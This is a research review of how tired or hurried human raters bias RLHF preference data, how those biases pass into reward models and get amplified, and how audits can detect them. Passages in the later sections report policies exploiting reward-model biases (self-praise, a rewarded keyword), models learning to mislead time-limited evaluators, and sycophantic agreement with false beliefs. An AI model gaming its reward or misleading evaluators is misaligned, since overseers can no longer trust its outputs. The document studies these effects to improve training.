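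Time on task alone therefore probably lowers a rater's accuracy by no more than one or two percentage points over a couple of hours, if she slept normally, sets her own pace and can stop when she is tired. Practice may offset even that loss early in a session. The loss could be larger for a rater who works five hours against a timer, or late at night because she cannot afford to refuse the task. None of these studies followed people in those conditions. In the drift-diffusion example, halving the decision boundary lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points on a moderately difficult comparison, so a tight time limit could reduce accuracy far more than a long but unhurried session.

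## Which responses tired or hurried raters come to favour

When a time limit lowers a rater's accuracy, the harm depends on whether she guesses or favours responses with some feature, such as length. Researchers have measured several such biases in human raters but have rarely tested whether tiredness or haste strengthens them. The claim that it does rests mostly on inference from other tasks.

### How people simplify a decision

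In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick proposed that people give careless survey answers when answering well takes more effort than they want to spend. To answer well, they have to interpret the question, recall what is relevant, weigh it and pick an option. Krosnick used the economist Herbert Simon's term "satisficing" for settling for an answer that is good enough. Some people do every step less thoroughly, while others skip the recalling and weighing altogether. They typically take the first acceptable option, agree with whatever statement they are given, give every item the same rating or answer "don't know". People satisfice more when the task is hard or when they lack ability or motivation, and tiredness could reduce both.

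Time pressure has similar effects. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) asked people to choose among four gambles, each with four possible payoffs. Boxes on a computer screen hid the payoffs and probabilities, and each opened only while the cursor was on it, so the researchers could see what people read and for how long. Sixteen people had 15 seconds for some choices and unlimited time for others. Another ten had a limit of 25 seconds.

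| | No limit | 15 seconds | No limit | 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened | 35 | 17 | 37 | 23 |
| Seconds per box | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Share of reading time on the likeliest outcome | 37% | 40% | 31% | 33% |

Under both time limits, people worked faster and opened fewer boxes. They also focused more on the most likely outcome, although in the 25-second group that change could be due to chance. Only the 15-second group showed signs of a different method, comparing all the gambles on one outcome instead of evaluating each gamble as a whole. Payne and colleagues suggest that people first speed up, then read selectively, and switch to a simpler rule only when time is very short. They inferred this order by comparing two small groups and did not observe anyone going through the stages.

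Under time pressure, a simple decision rule can work better than a thorough one. In the researchers' simulations, a program that tried to weigh every payoff by its probability ran out of time under the tightest limit and, when probabilities differed widely, achieved 28% of its untimed score. A program that looked only at the most likely outcome achieved 59% of that same untimed score. *When time is money* reports that this simple rule also does well when there is no deadline but delay is costly, as it is for a rater who earns a fixed amount per task.

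The shortcut works for gambles because the probabilities show which payoff matters most, but nothing in a chatbot's response shows which sentence should decide the comparison. A rater who is short of time may read only the openings, or judge by length and formatting, which she can compare without reading the responses.

*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) had people compare answers to coding questions on seven dimensions, from the viewpoint of an imagined user. In interviews afterwards, the annotators called the work difficult and "exhaustive", and several said they sometimes skimmed especially long responses and used rules of thumb to decide which was better. Annotators agreed with one another on 94% of comparisons for the original prompts but only 40% for personalised versions, which tended to be longer and to produce longer responses. The drop can't be attributed to skimming alone, because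 the personalised prompts also added requirements that raters had to judge on someone else's behalf. The figures also come from only a few dozen comparisons.

### Length and formatting

Tired or hurried raters can come to favour long responses, which look thorough even before they are read. In 2023 Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that longer responses accounted for much of the improvement that developers had credited to RLHF.

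More recent data suggest that people's own preference for longer responses is small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the responses people chose were only slightly longer on average than those they rejected, and that length alone predicted their choices poorly.

Formatting seems to matter more. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used collection of training data. When only one response contained a list, that response was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time. This would correspond to a Bradley–Terry score advantage of about 0.64 if the list were the only difference, but responses with lists may also be better in other ways.

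Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to produce pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Reward models strongly favoured the version with a list and disagreed with the majority of the judges on only about 15% of those pairs, so the judges must usually have favoured it too. But averaged over length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, the judges leaned slightly against the response that had more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12).

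The evidence that haste strengthens these preferences is indirect. It consists of the annotators' accounts of skimming, the experiments with gambles, and the earlier head-start example, in which haste roughly tripled the effect of length under one assumption about how the bias works. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where the public compares chatbots, warns that some voters may not read both responses and may go by length, tone or formatting, but it does not measure this. Haste could even favour the shorter response if a rater finishes only that one and chooses it because she knows what it contains.

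### Confident tone and missed errors

Checking a factual claim takes time, so a hurried rater may treat a confident tone as a sign that the claim is true. The best-known evidence that raters in general do this comes from a 2023 study in which Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had language models write responses that varied in assertiveness. A response's assertiveness affected how many factual errors people perceived in it. The study also found that people gave too little weight to factual accuracy in their overall preference ratings.

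Technical vocabulary impresses people less. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one response in a pair used jargon, it was labelled the better one 54.4% of the time. In the controlled pairs, reward models favoured jargon and vague claims far more than people did. No published study appears to have tested whether people trust an assertive tone more when they are tired or rushed.

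A rater can also miss an error because she stops reading before she reaches it. *compar:IA* mentions "prefix bias", in which the start of a response has too much influence on the judgment, but the work it cites concerns reward models. For human raters, there are only scattered examples. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a rater who gave a response that merely repeated the user's prompt 1 out of 100 on one occasion and 47 on another. They take the higher score as a sign that the rater had not read carefully.

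A preference for a wrong answer doesn't prove that the rater overlooked the mistake. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), in 16 of the 57 comparisons where people expressed a preference, they chose the conversation that an automatic judge had scored as less correct. They may have missed an error, the judge may have been wrong, or they may have cared about something else. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large evaluation of chatbots in several languages, reports that people still picked a winner in 53% of the comparisons where they had marked both responses as containing made-up information.

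Haste probably causes more missed errors than long hours do. Specialists who read breast scans for two hours or more did not miss more cancers, but people given 15 seconds to choose a gamble opened fewer than half as many boxes of information as people with more time. Neither group was comparing texts, so applying these results to preference rating is an inference, though the one about haste is fairly safe when raters don't have time to read both responses.

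### Agreement with the user

Suppose a user writes that antibiotics cure colds and asks which one to take. Response A corrects the mistake, and response B recommends an antibiotic. To choose A with good reason, a rater has to know or find out that the user is wrong. B doesn't prompt her to check, because it agrees with the message she has just read. Krosnick's account of surveys also includes agreement among the shortcuts respondents take.

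Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that people sometimes preferred a well-written response that endorsed a user's mistaken belief over a correct response. Bharadwaj and colleagues found no such preference for flattery in their controlled pairs, where people chose the more flattering response about half the time.

The two results may differ because the flattery in the newer experiment was easy to spot, such as gushing praise for the user's "insightful question". A rater can dislike such praise at a glance, but she has to check the facts to see what is wrong with a calm, fluent endorsement of a false belief. Time pressure should therefore favour the endorsement more than the praise, though nobody seems to have tested this.

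### Position, repetition and ties

Human raters show little sign of favouring a response because they read it first, when it might set the standard for the other, or last, when it might be fresher in memory. In Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Most of that gap came from tasks in which one response was only slightly better, where a slight bias would matter most. But Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Annotators also scored the second response as more helpful in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%, a gap of about the same size.

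Randomising the order of the responses removes that uncertainty. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second response almost exactly half the time across nearly 28,000 comparisons with randomised positions. The split could still be even if some raters favoured the left and others the right. *PARIKSHA* checked for this by repeating a tenth of its comparisons with the sides swapped, and more than 90% of the human verdicts stayed the same.

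Randomising which side each response appears on also means that position bias, or a habit of repeating the last answer, adds only random error. The earlier studies of translation scores and event ordering found carry-over between answers, but in opposite directions, so it is hard to predict which habit a tired preference rater would fall into.

Ties are harder to interpret because a tired rater can use one to avoid a difficult decision. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, annotators called 39 of 96 comparisons equally good, but the count alone doesn't show how many of those ties were chosen for that reason. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, treats the tie option as a design choice that changes the data a developer collects.

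Wang and colleagues did not let annotators choose a tie because they wanted them to commit to a preference and look more closely at small differences. Several annotators judged each task, and the researchers removed the 22% of tasks in which the choices averaged out to no preference. A developer who collects only one label per comparison cannot identify such tasks.

Slight preferences are also less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response again in 73.9% of the cases they had first rated "much better" but in only 58.6% of those rated "slightly better". A surface cue can most easily tip the choice when the comparison is close. If hurried raters settle close comparisons by length, removing the tie option would replace ties, which a developer could have left out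 of training, with labels biased towards longer responses. This is also an inference, since none of these researchers varied the time limit.

### Flagging harmful content

Developers also ask raters to flag harmful responses. Raters may flag fewer of them as a long session goes on, as the crowd workers did with offensive tweets. This drift has the best direct evidence of any error in this section, although the evidence is about tweets rather than model responses. When comparing two responses, a rater who no longer counts a passage as harmful may choose the response that contains it because that response is more detailed or helpful.

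Differences between people can look like effects of fatigue. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, had 109 people label tweets for misogynistic hate speech. Their politics, personality and sexist attitudes all affected how much they flagged. Day and night raters could therefore differ in views as well as experience. Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters gave lower harm ratings, but did not test whether tiredness was the reason.

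### Raters who hand the judgment to a chatbot

A rater can avoid the effort altogether by asking a chatbot which response is better. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes OpenAI contractors who lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor said that people were let go for it "all the time". Some projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, so even a small share of them could produce many labels this way, but no reliable count exists.

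Cox's report does not show that time pressure led raters to use AI. A dismissed contractor described needing "a little boost" and said the work brought no joy. Reviewers treat very fast work as one possible sign of AI use, which shows that AI saves time but not why raters use it. A clearer link to time pressure comes from the GlobalLogic rater mentioned earlier, who said managers told raters to ask Gemini and finish in five minutes. Another person, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response. Deliberately bad choices look like error in the data but are not caused by fatigue.

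A chatbot's labels reflect its biases. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, three chatbots' choices matched people's in about 70% of comparisons and one another's in about 80%. All three favoured the second response, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. The older GPT-4o-mini instead favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026).

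Randomising the sides deals with position bias but not with a chatbot's bias towards flattery. The chatbots that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, all from early 2025 or before, chose the flattering response in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. Suppose raters have no preference for flattery themselves but pass one comparison in five to a chatbot that picks the flattering response 80% of the time. The flattering response would then win 56% of all comparisons, a score advantage of about 0.24. Newer chatbots may be less biased, but any bias they have would appear in the labels of every rater who uses the same chatbot.

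### When the preference is sincere

Some of these preferences may not be errors. A numbered list can be easier to follow than a paragraph, and if users share the raters' taste for lists, a reward model that learns it has learned a real user preference. *JudgmentBench* (2026) argues that a better legal answer may have to be longer, because good legal work deals with edge cases and details. *compar:IA* argues more generally that many such effects reflect how people judge rather than labelling mistakes.

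This is a good reason not to treat every preference for length or formatting as a sign of careless rating, but it does not explain why the preference would change with the time available. If a rater chooses lists in 60% of comparisons when she has plenty of time and 70% when she has two minutes, haste accounts for the extra ten points, even if the 60% reflects a sincere preference. *JudgmentBench* rewrote the weaker response in 300 legal comparisons to reverse which response was longer, then had returning annotators judge the new pairs. Randomly assigning time limits to comparisons like these could show whether haste makes people give more weight to length or less weight to quality.

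A different defence of quick labels is that users are in a hurry too. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) gave evaluators two minutes per response to imitate users who judge quickly, and paid them by the number of pairs. A quick judgement makes sense for tone and layout, which users also take in at a glance, but much less for the ibuprofen question, where a user who likes the wrong answer at first sight may then take the drug.

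The table ranks the errors by how well the evidence connects them to tiredness or haste, starting with the strongest.

| Error | Do human raters show it? | Does tiredness or haste increase it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging less content as harmful | Measured, in people labelling tweets | Measured over a session: fairly good evidence for offensive language, weak for hate speech. Haste is untested. |
| Missing factual errors | Measured, mainly in 2023 work on assertive responses | Inferred for haste, because people read less under a time limit. Breast-scan readers did not miss more after hours of work. |
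| Favouring longer or better formatted responses | Measured: slight for length, larger for lists | Inferred, partly from raters who said they skimmed long responses |
| Handing the judgment to a chatbot | Reported by contractors, but nobody knows how often it happens | One rater's account blames pressure to finish quickly. Other cases have other or unknown causes. |
| Trusting a confident tone | Measured in 2023 | Inferred |
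| Repeating the last answer | Mixed, and only from other kinds of labelling | Mixed: the habit faded during a session among careful workers |
| Overusing or avoiding ties | Unclear, because a tie can be honest | Inferred from research on satisficing |
| Rewarding agreement with the user | Mixed: found in 2023, but not for open flattery in 2025 | Untested |
| Favouring the first or left response | Little or no sign of it when positions are random | Untested in preference rating. In one travel survey, the bias was strongest at the start. |

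## How rater errors pass into the reward model

A label given during a lapse in attention trains the reward model like any other label. How much harm these lapses do depends on which responses they favor and whether they are concentrated on particular prompts or in particular groups of raters.

### When lapses reverse a preference

In the two pairs from the earlier example, careful raters choose the better response 88% of the time when the scores differ by 2 points and 57% of the time when they differ by 0.3. We now assume that raters lapse on 20% of comparisons and that the better response is the shorter one in both pairs.

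| Share of labels for the better response | Clear pair | Close pair |
|---|---|---|
| No lapses | 88% | 57% |
| 20% lapses, decided by coin flip | 80% | 56% |
| 20% lapses, all for the longer response | 70% | 46% |

When raters who lapse choose at random, the score gap shrinks from 2 to 1.42 for the clear pair and from 0.3 to 0.24 for the close pair. The better response still scores higher however many judgments are random, as long as some are careful. If every lapse instead favors the longer response, and that response is the worse one, the clear pair's gap shrinks to 0.87. In the close pair, a reward model that fits these labels scores the worse response 0.16 higher.

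Let λ be the share of judgments that are lapses and Δ the true score gap. If every lapse goes to the worse response, the better one wins only when the rater is paying attention and prefers it. The preference reverses when

(1 − λ)σ(Δ) < 1/2

which is the same as Δ < ln(1 / (1 − 2λ)) for any λ below one half. With lapses on 20% of judgments, every pair with a gap below 0.51 reverses, which means every pair where fewer than 62.5% of careful raters favour the better response. At 7%, the higher of the two lapse rates in the 12-minute experiment with three-digit numbers, the threshold is a gap of 0.15, or 54% of careful raters. Lapses at that rate would reverse only near ties.

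Real raters are unlikely to lapse so consistently. If three-quarters of the lapses go to the longer response and the rest to the shorter one, the better, shorter response in the close pair still wins 51% of the time. When the longer response is the better one, lapses in its favour exaggerate its lead. If every lapse in the close pair went to it, its share would rise from 57% to 66% and the score gap would more than double. A dataset contains both kinds of pair, and a simple bonus for length roughly fits them all.

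### Prompts that always come late

Even lapses in which raters choose at random can distort a reward model if they are more common on some prompts than on others. Suppose a vendor sends out writing prompts in the morning, when raters lapse on 5% of comparisons, and medical prompts at the end of the shift, when they lapse on 25%. A true reward gap of 2 shrinks to 1.83 in the writing data and to 1.30 in the medical data, so training pushes the policy less strongly towards good answers on medical questions.

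The imbalance does more damage when the reward model has to trade one quality off against another. Suppose it learns the value of clarity from the morning prompts and the value of accuracy from the late ones. Careful raters value accuracy at 1.5 points and clarity at 1.2, so they prefer an accurate but unclear response to a clear but inaccurate one. After the lapses, the reward model learns 1.04 for accuracy and 1.13 for clarity, so it ranks the clear but inaccurate response higher. If the lapses had been spread evenly over 15% of all prompts, it would have learned 1.21 for accuracy and 0.99 for clarity and ranked the responses correctly.

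Error rates probably vary between prompts, whatever the schedule. *CleanRM* (2026) argues that a response that ignores an explicit instruction is easy to judge, but that raters' answers vary more when they must choose between practical help and empathy. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) makes a similar point about complex or ambiguous prompts, and estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons from Anthropic, are noisy. Some of those labels may reflect honest disagreement. A vendor that left the hardest prompts until last would widen the existing difference in error rates.

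### Errors that raters share

Random errors cancel out in a large dataset only if raters make them independently. People who work for the same vendor, with the same timer, in the same busy week may all lean the same way. Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the variation in labels that comes from differences between groups. If n labels come from one group, they carry as much information as

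n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent labels. With a correlation of 0.01, 1,000 labels are worth about 91. Buying more from the same group barely helps, because the figure can never exceed 1/ρ, or 100. Spreading the 1,000 labels over ten unrelated groups would raise it to about 500.

Even a correlation of 0.01 represents a noticeable difference between groups. When two responses are evenly matched, it means the share of raters who choose the longer one varies between groups with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A developer who treats 1,000 labels from one group as independent would expect a margin of error of about 3 points on the win rate, but the true margin is about 10.

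No one appears to have measured this correlation among preference raters, but it can be high among AI judges. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checking, cites a finding that nine leading AI judges provide only about two independent votes. In the formula above, that implies a correlation of about 0.44. The correlation would also rise among human raters if they all consulted the same chatbot.

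### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, follow the whole chain from working conditions to the trained model. They propose that a rater's preferences depend partly on her state, which includes her emotions and attention. In state s, she scores the responses differently from how she would in another state:

P(A preferred to B in state s) = σ(r(A | s) − r(B | s))

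The reward model fits the average over all the states in the data. Suppose a fraction f of the labels come from raters in an altered state, which changes the probability of choosing A by δ. If the probability would otherwise be p₀, the average becomes

p = p₀ + fδ

and the score gap moves by

Δr = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

If a fifth of the labels shift by 15 percentage points toward one response, an evenly matched pair moves from 50% to 53%, and that response gains a reward advantage of 0.12. This happens even if raters make errors independently. Correlation between raters doesn't change the average shift fδ, but it makes the shift harder to measure because it reduces the effective number of labels. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

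These inputs are illustrative. If a third of the labels shifted by two points, which is closer to the plausible effect of a long but unhurried session, the advantage would be only 0.03. If haste shifted the same share of labels by ten points, the advantage would be 0.13.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are also more concerned with distress than with tiredness or haste. They suggest that raters under prolonged psychological strain come to prefer responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. From this they derive five predictions:

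- Raters favour unconditional validation more strongly the longer their total exposure to distressing content.
- Trained models show this style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
- Models trained with different groups of raters, working under different conditions, differ most on prompts related to trauma.
- On prompts about distress, affected models offer much more validation relative to coping strategies and practical suggestions.
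- When a prompt falls between a need for support and a safety risk, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models tend to engage supportively instead of refusing.

Only the first prediction is about raters' own choices, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The other four are about the models' outputs, but a company could produce the same style on purpose. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the whole account as a hypothesis. They have no direct evidence that preference raters underwent such a change or that it affected any model, and most of their evidence about working conditions comes from content moderation. Their equations apply equally well to tired or rushed raters, but those cases need measurements too.

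### Experiments with corrupted labels

Researchers can measure how label errors affect a reward model by adding errors deliberately. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in up to half of them. Swapping 10% of the labels at random is equivalent to raters guessing at random on 20% of comparisons, because half of the guesses are right. With 10% swapped, the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

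The average score gap was more sensitive to swapped labels, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss most of the loss. The gap halved when Wu swapped about 16% of the labels for a model with 86 million parameters, and about 33% for one with 2 billion. Both models are far smaller than those leading developers use, and the difference between them suggests that larger reward models may cope better.

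Random swaps also strengthened the correlation between response length and score, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped, although the swaps did not favour long responses. Perhaps the reward model relies more on easily learned features when the labels carry less information about subtler ones. If so, random errors in the labels can cause systematic errors in the scores, which would make coin-flip lapses more harmful than the arithmetic suggests.

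Wu then chose which 30% of the labels to swap. Swapping labels on the clearest pairs left most of the signal intact, while swapping them on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. This is worrying because raters are least consistent on close pairs. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas a tired rater who guessed on close pairs would still get about half of them right. The experiment is a better model of raters who consistently pick the wrong response on close pairs.

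Asking raters to explain their choices may not catch such errors. In a separate experiment, Wu had 50 people compare pairs of responses and then justify some of their choices. In 200 cases, Wu presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed the switch in only 9% of those cases, and many wrote a justification for the response they had rejected.

Other experiments also suggest that training tolerates a lot of random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 84.3% on RewardBench, a standard test, with its original labels and 75.7% when half of the labels were arbitrary. It scored between 80.8% and 84.6% when the researchers shifted the rating scale systematically. This second result does not show that training tolerates a bias towards long or confident responses, because a shifted scale is a calibration error and does not favour such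 responses.

If raters guess at random on a fraction λ of comparisons, detecting a slight preference as reliably as before takes about 1/(1 − λ)² times as many labels, or 56% more when λ is 20%. For a large company, buying those labels may be cheaper than changing how raters work. But extra labels don't help with the close pair where raters who lapse always choose the longer response. The worse response comes out ahead about three-quarters of the time with 100 labels and practically always with 10,000.

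Random error can also harm training if there is enough of it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which one language model learned mathematics almost as well when the rewards on 40% of questions were wrong, reaching 72% on a test instead of 76%. Another model's training collapsed when 30% were wrong. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that performance on simulated control tasks dropped once the share of swapped labels approached 50%. It also reports that labels from real people contradicted the known reward in 55% of comparisons for one task and 60% for another. Random labels would contradict it in about 50%, so those people may have been judging by something other than what the reward measured.

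Rater errors do not always cancel out in language data. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and the average rating moved by 13.2 points out of 100. Errors scattered evenly around the same average would not have moved the rating that far. But the inconsistent raters may also have held different views from the others.

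### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

Training the policy can turn a slight bias in the scores into a strong habit. In the idealised version of this step, if β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model and one response scores Δr higher than another, training multiplies the odds of the first against the second by

e^(Δr / β)

Suppose a model starts out giving long and short answers equally often, and the two are equally good. Raters choose the longer one 60% of the time, so the reward model scores it 0.41 higher. With β = 1, the trained policy gives the long answer 60% of the time, matching the raters. With β = 0.2 the figure is 88%, and with β = 0.1 it is 98%.

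Optimisation enlarges real differences in quality in the same way, as it is meant to. If random error shrinks every gap in the same proportion, a developer can compensate with a weaker penalty. Weakening the penalty to make up for a length bias would only make the answers longer.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, under the ideal policy, agreement with a user's false belief becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(r/β) is higher among the starting model's agreeing responses than among its correcting ones. The change is small if the starting model almost always agrees or almost never does, because it then gives few responses of the other kind.

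They also show that the scores may not favour agreement even when raters favour it in most comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model works with log-odds, so a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many close ones. If raters favour the agreeing response 60% of the time in three pairs but only 10% of the time in a fourth, the average log-odds still favour correction. Hurried raters' mild preference for agreeing responses might therefore do no harm if they firmly reject the worst cases. The preference matters more if haste also makes them miss those cases.

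To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues took questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct answer, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring response from a growing number of candidates, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others. This supports the theory of amplification, but it doesn't show that fatigue contributed to the bias, because the experiment did not examine why the reward models had it.

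Wu tested the corrupted reward models the same way, by picking the highest-scoring of up to 64 candidate responses to each of 200 prompts. With half of the labels swapped, the selected responses were no better than random ones, yet their scores from the corrupted model still rose with the number of candidates. Wu measured quality with the reward model trained on the original labels, so the results don't account for any errors in those labels.

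A bias has the most effect when the policy can easily produce the favoured feature. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments in which the checker wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the checker instead accepted wrong answers that began with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy did not learn to exploit an error that was rewarded only half the time. Language models already produce long answers and lists, so a policy can easily exploit a bias towards them. Human raters favour length far less strongly than that checker favoured "python", though, so a collapse on that scale is unlikely.

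Some biases have little effect even when a policy could exploit them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers gave an AI judge a preference for certain words, formatting, tone or self-praise. Policies learned to exploit the preferences for certain words and for self-praise on both datasets. The self-praise bias lowered their benchmark scores from 33.3 to 23.7 on one dataset and from 47.4 to 36.1 on the other. But the researchers found no such exploitation of tone on one dataset or of formatting on the other. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that some reward errors barely affect training, while others speed up real improvement. Counting wrong labels is therefore a poor way to predict the harm.

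Collecting new labels during training can correct some of these errors, because raters then see the responses that the policy has learned to produce. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of labelling and retraining with small models. The policies exploited their reward models less with each round, especially when the researchers kept the labels from earlier rounds, but a little exploitation remained. The simulation replaced human raters with a larger reward model, which applied the same standard in every round. Human raters who favour long answers when rushed would bring that bias to each round, and their new labels would reinforce it in the reward model.

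### When hurried people judge the trained model

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then judged whether the outputs were correct, with three minutes for each question or ten minutes for each program. The reward for answers came from a model trained either on judgments of similar question-answering or on general chatbot preferences. The reward for programs came from two simple automatic tests.

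| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The outputs were barely more correct after training. The evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it, so they had not slackened. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which takes around 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

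The people who judged the finished models had time limits, but the people whose judgments were behind the task-specific reward did not, so these results do not show that hurried labels produce misleading models. The experiment does suggest how errors could build up. If a company asked equally hurried people to label the next round of training data, those people would approve more wrong answers than before, and the next reward model would learn from their approval.

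In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged Wen and colleagues' experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training software had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from the remaining text. The reward model had not seen the passages at all. When they supplied the full text, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering, accuracy in the general-reward setting rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They reran only this setting, one of three, and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers, but think Wen and colleagues' figures greatly overstate the effect.

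Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. The figures are still not sound estimates for ordinary RLHF, but the limited information makes the experiment more relevant to time pressure. A reward model that never sees the passage is like a rater who has no time to read it. Neither can check an answer against the passage, so a persuasive argument is the surest way to a high score. In Chandna and colleagues' corrected version, the reward model has the full text and the policy learns to answer correctly. Most hurried raters fall between these two cases. No published experiment appears to have trained one reward model on hurried labels and another on unhurried labels for the same comparisons. Such an experiment would show how much the raters' haste changes the policy.

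## Audits that can detect fatigue and haste

A developer can look for signs that its raters are tired or rushed without training a second reward model, but it has to record the conditions of each judgment and plant some comparisons as tests. Few public datasets include these records and test comparisons, so much of the evidence on how well the tests work comes from other kinds of labelling.

### What to record

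An auditor needs several facts about each label besides the choice itself.

| Record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| A pseudonymous rater ID | To compare each rater with herself |
| Session start and breaks | To calculate time on task |
| Position of the comparison in the session | To compare early judgments with late ones |
| Local time | To tell 10:00 from 22:00, which a timestamp alone can't do |
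| Reading time and decision time, separately | To tell a rater who skims from one who decides quickly |
| Side of the screen for each response | To find a habit of choosing left or right |

Public preference datasets contain little of the information needed to detect fatigue and haste. Time on task, breaks and workload are usually missing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who propose an audit of finished models, note that timestamps are often available but rater IDs are less reliably available. If a dataset has both, an auditor can reconstruct sessions by treating any long gap as a break, although the rater may have spent that time researching a hard prompt.

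PRISM, a collection of chatbot ratings from 1,500 people, is better suited than most datasets to audits for fatigue and haste because it links every rating to a pseudonymous ID and a profile of the participant (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). But participants held a median of only six conversations (*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, 2026), so PRISM provides little evidence about long sessions.

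*Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) also recorded how people read. The 300 participants each compared ten pairs of responses, which stayed blurred except where the participant moved the mouse. Participants skipped more words towards the end of a response, especially in the response they rejected, despite instructions to read both carefully. Ten comparisons are too few to show fatigue, but the skipping is direct evidence that preference raters often choose before they finish reading.

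### Agreement early and late

The easiest test to run checks whether raters agree less with one another the longer they work. It requires several labels per comparison but no planted items.

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, applied this test to about ten weeks of work. Three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative or neutral. Their agreement, corrected for chance, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The students also sped up, from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9, but the largest speed-up came while agreement was still stable.

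The students' average run of identical labels also grew, from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, which the researchers interpret as a sign of labelling on autopilot. But a change in the mix of labels could also explain the longer runs. A rater who called 60% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive, in random order, would average runs of about 1.85.

All three students worked through the batches in the same order, and the later batches coincided with tests and assignment deadlines. Harder tweets, outside pressure and fatigue could each have lowered agreement. The early agreement may also have been artificially high. Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within the same minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The software hid their labels from one another, but they labelled 901 tweets almost simultaneously and may have been sitting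 together and talking.

Giving each rater a separate random order keeps differences between items from being mistaken for fatigue. Each comparison then comes early for some raters and late for others, so hard comparisons can't cluster at the end for everyone. Beck and colleagues shuffled their tweets once and used the same order for all raters, which does not prevent such clustering.

Even when items appear in random order, raters become both more practiced and more tired as a session goes on. Randomly timed breaks can help separate the two effects, since a break should relieve tiredness without undoing practice. Tiredness can also increase agreement between raters, for example if tired raters all start choosing the longer response.

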